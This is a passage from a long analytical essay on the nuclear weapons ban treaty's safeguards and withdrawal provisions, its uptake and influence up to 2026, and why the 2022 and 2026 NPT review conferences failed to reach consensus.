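Two days before the vote, delegates were still debating whether to allow withdrawal at all. The final treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same ground as in the NPT. The member must wait twelve months instead of the NPT's three, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The wartime delay reduces the risk that a member would leave when it most wanted a nuclear weapon, but each government still judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy.

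Under Article 18, the ban treaty does not affect members' duties under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". France claimed that states could now leave the NPT and use the new treaty to appear committed to disarmament without verification. NATO also warned that the ban could undermine the NPT and IAEA inspections.

The French claim is wrong about verification, because the treaty requires inspections. The treaty also does not change the rules for leaving the NPT, and its preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of the system. But Article 18 implies that a member cannot rely on an older agreement to justify something the ban prohibits. This does not directly conflict with the NPT, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons but does not require anyone to have them. Article 18 is a problem, however, for a NATO member that has agreed to host nuclear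 weapons.

Members cannot attach reservations to exempt themselves from particular articles. Two-thirds of them can adopt an amendment and no single state can block it, whereas any nuclear-weapon state can block an amendment to the NPT.

### The safeguards compromise

The dispute over the Additional Protocol followed governments into the negotiations. Giorgou describes three groups:

- Some delegations wanted to name the Additional Protocol as the required standard. Sweden and Switzerland pushed for this.
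- A few, including Brazil, would accept only the older comprehensive safeguards agreement.
- A minority wanted a short treaty with no safeguards at all.

The delegates soon agreed that leaving safeguards out would seem to invite states to abandon existing inspections. They also agreed on stricter rules for states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017. One state strongly opposed applying those rules to countries that had disarmed earlier, such as South Africa, and the idea failed.

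Article 3 requires states without nuclear weapons to keep whatever IAEA safeguards obligations they had when the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. A member without a comprehensive safeguards agreement must bring one into force within 18 months of joining. Both requirements are "without prejudice to any additional relevant instruments" that a state may adopt in future. Delegates understood this phrase to include the Additional Protocol, but opponents would not allow wording that encouraged states to adopt it.

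Article 4 sets a different standard for states that give up nuclear weapons. Their safeguards must provide "credible assurance" that declared material stays in peaceful use and that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity in the country. The IAEA uses nearly the same words to describe what it can establish when a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

The result reverses the NPT's inequality. Under the NPT, the states with nuclear weapons face the lightest inspections, whereas under the ban treaty they would face the strictest. Supporters defend this by arguing that a former nuclear-armed state would have the expertise, and perhaps hidden material, to rebuild its arsenal. That is a good reason for stricter checks on such states, but not for weaker checks on everyone else, since Iraq and Libya both ran secret programmes without ever having a bomb.

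Supporters of the protocol could in theory have forced a vote. Whyte Gómez instead left contested proposals out so that the treaty would have broad support. Brazil had sponsored the negotiations and had a large nuclear industry, so losing its support would have hurt the treaty. Without the consensus rule, the nuclear-armed states could not veto the treaty, but the coalition still needed its own members to sign. The boycott probably helped Brazil too, because it kept Australia, Canada and other strong supporters of the protocol out of the talks.

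### Does Article 3 fix an outdated standard?

John Carlson, a former Australian safeguards official, has repeatedly criticized the treaty's safeguards provisions. Carlson (2020), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, argues that it should have required the highest level of safeguards for everyone "without discrimination". Carlson (2021), in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Safeguards Standard*, adds that allowing states to adopt an Additional Protocol later is no substitute for requiring them to have one. He also worries that states without one could cite the ban treaty as proof that they don't need one under the NPT.

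Giorgou replies that the comprehensive agreement is only a minimum, and that the "without prejudice" phrase leaves room for the protocol and any stricter standard the IAEA may develop. She also says the treaty goes beyond the NPT by requiring members that already had a protocol to keep it. Nystuen and colleagues agree, noting that an NPT member could apparently give up its protocol without violating the NPT.

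The treaty's text supports the drafters against the charge that they weakened existing safeguards. Most governments already thought that the NPT does not require a protocol, so holdouts gained little from a second treaty that also did not require one. But the text supports Carlson on the narrower point that Article 3 sets an outdated minimum. It names the IAEA's model agreement from the 1970s, and members may stay at that level however much inspection methods improve. The phrase Giorgou relies on allows a state to do more but does not require it to.

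Her argument that a compulsory protocol would have exceeded the conference's mandate is also weak. The Assembly's resolution set no limit on safeguards and said that new measures should "complement and strengthen" the existing system. The drafters could have applied Article 4's standard of credible assurance to all members. That standard describes what inspections must achieve without naming a particular document, so it would have allowed for later improvements.

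The promise in Article 3 to keep an existing protocol also applies only to protocols that were in force when the treaty itself took effect, even for states that joined later. Timor-Leste joined in 2022 and brought its first safeguards agreement and its protocol into force in 2024. The ban treaty obliges it to keep the agreement but apparently not the protocol.

The practical effect has been small so far. In November 2021, Carlson counted 19 of the treaty's 56 members without an Additional Protocol in force. Only two of the 19, Malaysia and Venezuela, had nuclear facilities. Algeria and Brazil also had facilities and no protocol, but they had signed the treaty without ratifying it. None of the four had brought a protocol into force by the end of 2025, according to Norwegian People's Aid.

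Carlson would ideally amend the treaty, but an amendment binds only the members that ratify it, so a government determined to avoid the protocol could refuse to ratify it. More practically, he suggests that the members without a protocol conclude one voluntarily, with encouragement from the rest.

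## 2017 to 2026: what the ban treaty has changed

The ban treaty opened for signature in September 2017 and required fifty ratifications to take effect. Honduras supplied the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty came into force 90 days later, on 22 January 2021. By November 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying. None of these 101 states has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's.

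### Who has joined

Signing commits a government to much less than ratifying. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor sorts the 197 states that could join by what they have actually done:

| Position at the end of 2025 | States | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 74 | The whole treaty |
| Signatory | 25 | Not defeating the treaty's purpose before they ratify |
| Other supporter (latest UN vote was yes) | 41 | Nothing |
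| Undecided (abstained or never voted) | 13 | Nothing |
| Opposed (latest UN vote was no) | 44 | Nothing |

Tonga joined the ban treaty in July 2026 (Matangi Tonga, *Tonga signs three key UN treaties on nuclear disarmament and ocean conservation*, 2026), and Gabon signed it that September. Brazil, which sponsored the negotiations, has still not ratified it.

The treaty's growth has slowed. According to Rosa Hernández and Kimball's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* (2022), the treaty had 66 ratifications by June 2022, so 16 states joined in the twenty months after Honduras. Only nine have joined in the four years since. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) argues that the pace since the pandemic has resembled that of the NPT and the 1972 biological weapons convention at the same age. This seems a little generous, because the NPT had 91 parties by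 1975, seven years after it opened for signature, when the UN had about 50 fewer members than it has now.

Most of the treaty's parties had already banned nuclear weapons. At the end of 2025, 60 of the 74 belonged to one of the five regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. For them, the treaty mainly adds duties to assist victims and not to use nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or help others with them.

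### Meetings of the parties

The parties first met in Vienna in June 2022, where they adopted a declaration and a 50-point plan for carrying out the treaty. They also set deadlines that the negotiators had left open. A nuclear-armed state that joins before disarming would have ten years to destroy its weapons, with a possible extension, and a state that hosts another country's weapons would have 90 days to have them removed.

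At the Vienna meeting, the treaty's members also created a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 experts, since few of them have specialists in nuclear weapons or in verifying their destruction. In 2023 the group recommended a new international study of what a nuclear war would do to the climate, the environment and society. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the treaty, took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which set up a 21-member panel in December 2024. France, Russia and Britain voted against it. The panel is one of the clearer cases of the treaty's members getting something done outside the treaty.

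At their second meeting, in New York in late 2023, the parties asked Austria to coordinate work on the security case against nuclear deterrence. The resulting report went to the third meeting in March 2025. Arms Control Today reported that the parties cited it in arguing that deterrence cannot work without a real risk of nuclear war, and that this risk endangers everyone. The third meeting also began a review of the scientific group's mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work*.

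The report's argument lets non-nuclear states speak about their own security, whereas the humanitarian conferences had mostly discussed the effects of a detonation. But supporters of deterrence already accept that it depends on risk, so a declaration is unlikely to change their minds.

### The first review conference

The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo as president. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

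Besides the parties and signatories, 46 states attended the meeting as observers. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Their absence made consensus easier to reach, so the contrast with the NPT's failed conferences is little evidence of which group of diplomats is better at compromise.

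In the declaration, the parties challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative" and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control as they add artificial intelligence to command and early-warning systems.

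The parties' most practical decision was to agree on a UN-managed programme to match communities affected by nuclear tests with offers of money and help from governments, charities and others. They put off creating an international trust fund, which would also have helped clean up contaminated land, but promised to keep working towards one.

The fund had been under discussion for years. At the 2025 meeting the parties had asked for a report on it by the end of July 2026, in time for the review conference. They had not decided whom it should help first. The Federation of American Scientists describes a fund that would pay for studies of community health, which would guide the aid. According to a United Nations (2025) paper, many affected communities wanted medical and psychological care to come first. They were also frustrated that the states responsible for the tests had kept most of their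 own medical studies secret.

The matching programme can start sooner than a fund, but a community will get help only if someone offers it. The United States, Britain and France, which conducted 318 tests across the Pacific, have not joined the treaty.

Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week, a step ICAN describes as a vote in the National Assembly. The conference may have influenced the timing. But France has had a compensation law since 2010, seven years before the ban treaty, and British veterans had campaigned for decades, so both governments had strong domestic reasons to act.

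### How the nuclear-armed states responded

On the day the treaty was adopted in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They also rejected any claim that the treaty reflected customary international law or contributed to its development. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in October 2018, and India and Pakistan took the same position in January 2021.

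The United States also tried to stop the treaty from taking effect. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had joined. In the letter, which the Associated Press obtained, the administration said they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw their ratifications. It also called the treaty dangerous to the NPT. No government withdrew, and Honduras ratified within days of the AP's report.

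The repeated statements about customary law have a specific legal purpose. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The rule then binds every state, including those that never signed a treaty on the subject. There is an exception for a "persistent objector", a state that does three things:

- It objects clearly while the rule is still forming.
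- It makes the objection known to other states.
- It keeps objecting, so that its silence cannot count as acceptance.

A state that waits to object until the rule exists cannot use the exception. The exception also does not apply to the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide.

The objectors probably don't need this protection yet. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no customary rule that specifically banned nuclear weapons, partly because many states had relied on deterrence for decades. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 42 states that still base their defence policies on nuclear weapons: the nine that own them and 33 umbrella states. Widespread practice by the other 155 would not easily outweigh the practice of these 42, because international courts also consider the conduct of the states a rule would affect most.

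A customary ban would also change little for states that have not objected, because nearly all of them have already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. It would matter more as a ban on using nuclear weapons or on helping a nuclear-armed ally, but NATO's members have rejected that effect too.

### Has the treaty made nuclear weapons less acceptable?

Supporters hoped that the treaty would stigmatise nuclear weapons, so that governments would find them harder to defend and eventually harder to keep. So far, the number of warheads available for military use has instead risen every year, from a low of 9,272 in 2017, when the treaty was adopted, to 9,745 at the beginning of 2026. The total number of warheads, 12,187, is still falling slightly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

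The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the president of the UN General Assembly told the review conference that this left no binding limits on those arsenals for the first time since 1972. In March, France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades. Debate about acquiring nuclear weapons has also grown in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, all of which have promised in the NPT not to acquire them.

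The ban treaty did not cause any of this. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, doubts about American protection and China's growing arsenal are much better explanations. Governments might have built even more without the treaty, but there is no sign of that in the numbers.

The treaty is more likely to have affected how governments talk about nuclear weapons. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, "whether they be explicit or implicit". Five months later the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The members' declaration may have helped make such wording familiar. But Russia was making nuclear threats at the time, which gave G20 governments a reason to object regardless of the treaty.

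### Banks and pension funds

The negotiators left an explicit ban on financing out of the treaty, but campaigners hoped that investors would still treat nuclear weapons like other banned arms. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. It did so even though the Netherlands had voted against the treaty six months earlier.

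ICAN and PAX publish regular counts of the investors behind the main companies that make nuclear weapons:

| Report | Financial institutions with links to the companies | Shares and bonds held |
|---|---|---|
| *Perilous Profiteering* (2021) | 338 | Not comparable |
| *Untenable Investments* (2024) | 287 | $477 billion |
| *At Great Cost* (2025) | 260 | $514 billion |

The number of investors fell by almost a quarter in about three years, while the value of the remaining investments rose. Higher share prices probably account for much of the rise. Even so, a company loses little when one fund sells its shares to another, and governments pay these companies through long contracts that do not depend on shareholders' opinions.

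It is also unclear how many investors dropped makers of nuclear weapons because of the treaty. Norway's government pension fund began excluding them in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before the treaty existed.

The ban treaty has few European members, which limits its influence on European investment rules. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to define the "prohibited weapons" that certain sustainable investments must avoid as landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. It chose weapons banned by treaties that most EU members had joined. Nuclear weapons did not qualify because, among EU members, only Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the ban treaty.

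### Policy in umbrella states

No umbrella state has joined the treaty, and their interest in it has declined since 2022. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, sent observers to the first meeting of the parties. The Netherlands did not attend the second. None of the 31 umbrella states that vote against the treaty attended the third. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor links their absence to the security situation in Europe.

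Sweden's change of position is probably the most telling. It helped write the ban treaty and voted to adopt it in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign for the time being, and joined NATO in 2024. It now relies on nuclear weapons for its defence because it came to see Russia as a greater danger.

Australia has moved slightly the other way. In 2022 it began abstaining in UN votes on the treaty instead of voting no, and it planned to send the deputy speaker of its lower house to observe the 2026 review conference, according to the Japanese disarmament campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*. But its defence policy has not changed. Kawasaki also writes that some politicians in Japan want to revise the country's long-standing policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, expecting the United States to deploy a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia.

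### What voters think

Public opinion in these countries is more favourable to the treaty than government policy. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan. About 75% wanted Japan to join, 17.7% were opposed and 7.3% were undecided. As an experiment, some participants first read arguments against the treaty or learned that others opposed it. These messages could lower support, but the researchers thought the government was unlikely to turn a majority against the treaty this way.

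In a similar experiment with 1,219 Americans, reported in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), the same researchers tested which kinds of criticism could turn people against the treaty. A majority again supported the treaty at first, and some of the criticism reduced that support.

Most people know little about the treaty, so these surveys probably measure a general dislike of nuclear weapons more than a considered view about giving up an alliance's protection. *When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* (Onderco and colleagues, 2021) separated the two by asking Dutch respondents about the conditions for joining. They were more willing to join if nuclear-armed states or other NATO members also joined. Later surveys by Onderco and colleagues found that people in Germany and the Netherlands had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence after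 Russia invaded Ukraine.

A politician in an umbrella state can therefore cite a real majority for the treaty, but that majority may not last through a campaign about what joining would involve. No government in these countries has yet had to find out, because voters rarely choose a party for its nuclear weapons policy.

### Has it damaged the NPT?

Critics predicted that states would use the ban as an excuse to leave the NPT or avoid inspections. After nine years no state has done so. Every party to the ban treaty is still bound by the NPT.

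Less direct harm is harder to rule out. The two groups of states now have another subject to argue about at NPT meetings, and some diplomats who might have looked for compromises there spend their time on the ban instead. But the NPT conferences of 2022 and 2026 broke down over Ukraine and Iran, not over the ban treaty. The final draft in 2026 mentioned the ban only a few times, according to the news agency IPS. The same draft mentioned the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing for the first time, so the work on victims may be influencing NPT talks even where the ban is unwelcome.

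### The comparison with landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters say nine years is too short a test. France and China, two of the five nuclear-weapon states, did not join the NPT until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. This is a good reason for patience, but the precedent is limited because the NPT let both countries keep their weapons.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty prefer to cite two precedents, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States stopped making new ones for many years. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop producing them, partly because of weak demand and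 partly because of the political climate around the weapon. A treaty can evidently affect companies and armed forces in a country that refuses to join.

The critics' best reply is that the nuclear ban has not removed a single warhead, because no country that joined still had any. South Africa and Kazakhstan had disposed of theirs in the 1990s, and no other party has ever had its own. By contrast, Britain, France, Germany and Italy had all made or stockpiled landmines, so they had to give something up to join the landmine ban. Landmines were also easier to give up, because armies had other ways to slow an enemy's advance. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons believe that nothing else would deter a nuclear attack.

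Recent events have weakened the precedent itself. Several European states decided that they needed the banned weapons again:

| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | February 2026 |

All five border Russia and gave the threat from Russia as their reason. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine treaty, which does not provide for suspension. The United States, which is outside both treaties, had sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024.

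More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty, and most show no sign of wanting the weapons back. So the stigma against landmines has lasted where governments feel reasonably safe and has given way in several places where they fear invasion. This is a serious problem for the nuclear ban, because it most needs to persuade nuclear-armed states and their allies, which say they keep nuclear weapons for that situation.

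A ban can have a lasting effect even on members that withdraw. Finland destroyed about a million mines while it was a member of the landmine treaty, and must now pay to replace them. If a nuclear-armed state ever dismantled its arsenal under the nuclear ban treaty, rebuilding it would be far slower and more visible than making new mines. But the landmine treaty had this effect because some of its members had mines to destroy, and no country with nuclear warheads has yet joined the nuclear ban treaty.

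## 2022 and 2026: two more failed conferences and what explains the failures

The NPT's tenth review conference met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022, more than two years late because of the pandemic. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March. Shells hit the plant at the end of the conference's first week.

The war bore directly on the treaty. The invasion violated security assurances that Russia had given Ukraine in 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The occupation also made it hard for the IAEA to check the nuclear material at the plant.

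### How Russia stopped the 2022 document

By the middle of the third week, none of the three main committees could agree on a report. The conference president, Argentine diplomat Gustavo Zlauvinen, asked about two dozen states to work on the hardest passages at Finland's UN mission. The Middle East zone, which had caused the 2015 conference to fail, caused little trouble this time because Egypt and the United States had agreed on the wording early.

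*Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* (Rosa Hernández and Kimball, 2022) reports that Ukraine and dozens of other states wanted the document to hold Russia responsible by name. The final draft (United Nations, *Working paper of the President on the Final Document*, 2022) expressed "grave concern" about military activities near the plant and stressed the "paramount importance" of Ukrainian control over it, but did not mention Russia in this context.

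Russia had asked for every paragraph about Ukraine's nuclear plants to be deleted, arguing that even neutral wording would destroy any chance of consensus. But it apparently did not seek a compromise with other delegations. It brought its amendments to Zlauvinen only on the last afternoon, when nobody had time to negotiate them.

Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, suggests that Russia did not want to be isolated and was waiting for the conference to collapse over something else. Nothing else did bring it down, so Russia had to object alone. Its delegate told the closing session that "many other delegations" were also unhappy enough to reject the text, but their statements over the next several hours proved him wrong.

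### Why other states would have accepted a weak text

On disarmament, the 2022 draft mostly restated old promises. Its main points were:

- the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 were still valid, including the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals;
- the United States and Russia would pursue negotiations on a successor to New START before it expired in 2026;
- the nuclear-weapon states would report on disarmament twice in each review cycle;
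- they would keep their weapons at the "lowest possible alert levels" and avoid "inflammatory rhetoric" about using them.

Only the promise about New START set a deadline for disarmament. Many non-nuclear-weapon states had called for benchmarks and timelines, although Mukhatzhanova notes that they proposed few specific ones. The nuclear-weapon states rejected the whole idea. China also opposed a call for states to voluntarily stop producing fissile material for weapons, and the draft's list of disarmament actions did not include such a call.

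States also disagreed about which nuclear threats to condemn. The United States, Britain and France wanted to criticise Russia's threats over Ukraine but not threats that "serve defensive purposes". Austria, Ireland and many developing states wanted to condemn all nuclear threats, fearing that singling out Russia's would make ordinary deterrence look legitimate. The final draft condemned no threats and kept only the promise about rhetoric.

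The ban treaty got one paragraph, which gave the dates of its adoption, its entry into force and its members' first meeting. The members had wanted the conference to say that the ban complements the NPT and helps to carry out Article VI, but they had decided beforehand not to make it the centre of the debate, and they settled for the dates. The nuclear-weapon states had called the treaty a threat to the NPT, but they could accept a paragraph that contained no judgement of it.

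Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan, said her government would have joined the consensus even though the document was "well below our expectations". Mukhatzhanova thinks most non-nuclear-weapon states felt the same and wanted to show unity at a dangerous time. They would also have given up little by accepting the 2022 draft, because it explicitly reaffirmed the thirteen steps of 2000. In 2005, many governments had feared that a weak document would replace those steps.

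### The attacks on Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They began a second series of strikes on 28 February 2026, two months before the eleventh review conference opened on 27 April. Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the facilities were under IAEA safeguards. The United States is one of the treaty's original sponsors, and Israel has never joined it.

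At the conference, Iran and some other states said the attacks had broken international law. Many others, including Western governments, wanted the document to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States said Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

Both complaints can be valid. A state that breaks its inspection agreement does not give others permission to bomb its nuclear plants, and it must still accept inspections if it is bombed. The NPT gives little help with such attacks because, unlike the African zone treaty, it has no clause on them.

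The attacks could also make inspections harder elsewhere. A government under safeguards has to tell the IAEA where its nuclear plants are. If it comes to believe that declaring a plant makes the plant easier to find but no safer from attack, it has less reason to declare the next one. This is speculation, since intelligence agencies would probably have known about Iran's main sites anyway.

The quarrel began on the first day, when the United States led a long objection to the NAM's nomination of Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Diplomats from 130 states attended, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

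### From 13 pages to eight

The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page first draft unusually early to leave more time for negotiation. The fifth and last version, which he issued at midnight as the final day began, was eight pages long.

The comparison below uses the 2022 text, Flatoff and Kimball's report, Elbahtimy's account of the last day, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

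| Subject | Final draft of 2022 | Earlier drafts of 2026 | Last draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian arms limits | Negotiate a successor to New START before 2026 | A successor to New START | "Constructive dialogue" among the nuclear-weapon states |
| The treaty's permanence does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely | Included | Included | Removed or weakened |
| Reports by the nuclear-weapon states | Twice in every cycle | Presented for open discussion in every cycle | Presented in a "private plenary", in the next cycle only |
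| Test ban | Bring it into force urgently | Included | Kept, with a call on nuclear-weapon states to ratify |
| Zaporizhzhia plant | Ukrainian control | The IAEA's safety principles for the plant | General wording about attacks on nuclear facilities |
| Ban treaty | Its main dates | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Viet also dropped passages on no first use of nuclear weapons, keeping humans in control of them, and stationing them in allied countries. Paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were removed in the last round, apparently because Russia objected. Their removal upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. Some of the cuts therefore came from trying to satisfy everyone, and not all of them helped the nuclear-weapon states as a group.

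The cuts on disarmament had a clearer source. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments. Kimball writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that these states forced out any promise to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to hold discussions on an "urgent" basis. The remaining text called for dialogue that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". This was weaker than Article VI of the treaty, which already obliges the five states to pursue negotiations in good faith.

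In an Arms Control Association statement, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), Kimball accused the five of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against other states. Kimball directs the association, which campaigns for disarmament, and his accusation is hard to check because the bargaining took place largely in private. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also says the five forced the removals, and Elbahtimy says many delegations saw the midnight deletions as the result of lobbying by the five.

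The five agreed on little else. The United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020 and proposed talks among all five. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. Russia and China regretted that the United States had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START, and urged it to consider Russia's offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Kmentt, who led Austria's delegation in 2022, had similarly observed at that time that the one thing the nuclear-weapon states could agree on was "no forward movement on nuclear disarmament".

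The other states did win one argument. The United States tried to remove support for the test ban treaty, but the great majority of delegations insisted on keeping it.

### One sentence about Iran

Earlier drafts covered both Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement and the attacks on its facilities at length. The last draft replaced this with one paragraph, the only one still in square brackets. It expressed "serious concern" about unresolved breaches, called for a prompt return to compliance, and emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

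The sentence would have had little legal effect. Article II already forbids Iran to make or acquire nuclear weapons while it belongs to the NPT. The word "never" would also have covered Iran after a withdrawal, which Article X allows, but a review conference cannot amend the treaty. The political effect would have been larger, because the conference would have criticised Iran by name while mentioning attacks on nuclear facilities only in general terms, without naming the United States or Israel.

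According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of the earlier passage condemning the attacks. Neither country gave way on the last day.

Viet could still have put a text to the conference. Iran would have had to object in public if he kept the sentence, and the United States if he deleted it. Instead, he announced that there was no consensus. "No one [state] blocked consensus", he told reporters afterwards, explaining that he had wanted to stay neutral.

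His choice spared both governments and let each blame the other. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran was "holding Treaty members hostage". Iran's delegate said the United States and its allies were misusing the conference and violating their own duty to disarm. The American claim is accurate but incomplete, because the draft was easy for the United States to accept once it contained the sentence the United States had demanded.

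We also cannot know who else would have objected. Elbahtimy thinks several other disputes could have prevented agreement on the text, and says indifference to the text was widespread even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Ireland, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, said afterwards that it had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States".

### A last attempt to save the review process

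Seven paragraphs of the draft were about improving the review process. In the closing session, the United States proposed adopting them as a separate decision, but the proposal failed. Japan supported it, Russia rejected it, and China said that taking out one part of a package would be selective. Chatham House reports that Iran also opposed it.

Zlauvinen had managed something similar in 2022, when the parties rejected the main document but agreed to create a working group on the review process (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A set of reforms was then nearly adopted at a preparatory meeting in May 2025. It failed on the final day because of disputes among nuclear-armed states, including China, according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025).

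The Netherlands and several other states had made a different proposal the day before the 2026 conference ended, which was to hold the next one in 2030 after two preparatory meetings instead of three. It also failed to win enough support.

### Who objected last

| Year | Final objection | Subject | What most other states wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | No single one: the United States, Egypt and Iran each blocked drafts | The promises of 2000, Iran, Israel and withdrawal | Recognition of past promises, with progress on both disarmament and enforcement |
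| 2015 | The United States, Britain and Canada | A conference on a Middle East zone | Stronger disarmament commitments, but they seemed ready to accept the draft |
| 2022 | Russia | The Zaporizhzhia plant | Stronger disarmament commitments, but they were ready to accept the draft |
| 2026 | None in public: the United States and Iran were deadlocked | The sentence on Iran | Negotiations on disarmament and support for the test ban |

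The final objections at these conferences suggest that the failures were not a revolt by states that resent the treaty's inequality. The 2005 failure fits that explanation only partly, because Egypt was pursuing its dispute with Israel as well as defending the promises of 2000. In 2015 and 2022 the final objection came from nuclear-weapon states, joined in 2015 by an ally under American protection. Iran, which objected in 2026, was a non-nuclear-weapon state with a strong sense of unfair treatment, but it was mainly defending itself.

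The last objection doesn't fully explain what went wrong, because a state that expects someone else to block a bad text can stay quiet, as Russia did for most of August 2022. The Canadian disarmament magazine *The Ploughshares Monitor* accepted that Russia alone had blocked the document, but its article *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) argued that deep divisions had prevented even modest progress from the beginning. Those divisions explain why the draft was weak but not why the conference failed to adopt it, because Russia didn't object to its weakness.

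*How Does the Worsening Security Environment Impact Nuclear Disarmament?*, published by the American think tank CSIS, blames the 2022 failure on the security environment, specifically the war in Ukraine. Chatham House similarly calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the 2026 failure, but adds that another dispute might have had the same result. In its view, a conference that works by consensus cannot pass judgement on a war its most powerful members are taking part in.

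A bad security environment does not always lead to failure, though. Chatham House points to 1985, when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated to protect the treaty, and the conference reached consensus. In 1990, when their relations were much better, the conference failed over the test ban.

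The results seem to depend more on whether the major powers want an agreement enough to make concessions than on rivalry or resentment, neither of which explains every result. In 1985 both superpowers wanted one that much. In 2022 Russia apparently did not, and in 2026 the United States and Iran each preferred no document to one containing a sentence it opposed.

### Do broken disarmament promises weaken non-proliferation?

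Many non-nuclear-weapon states say the effects of inequality go beyond failed conferences. When the nuclear-weapon states neglect disarmament, they argue, everyone else becomes less willing to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

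The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined this "linkage hypothesis" in "Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation" (*International Security*, 2012). He collected the arguments for and against a link and sorted them by the kind of cause they relied on: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. He then asked how each was supposed to work and what evidence would count for or against it. He did not run a statistical test.

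International Security's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf's 2013 summary for policymakers, separates four possibilities:

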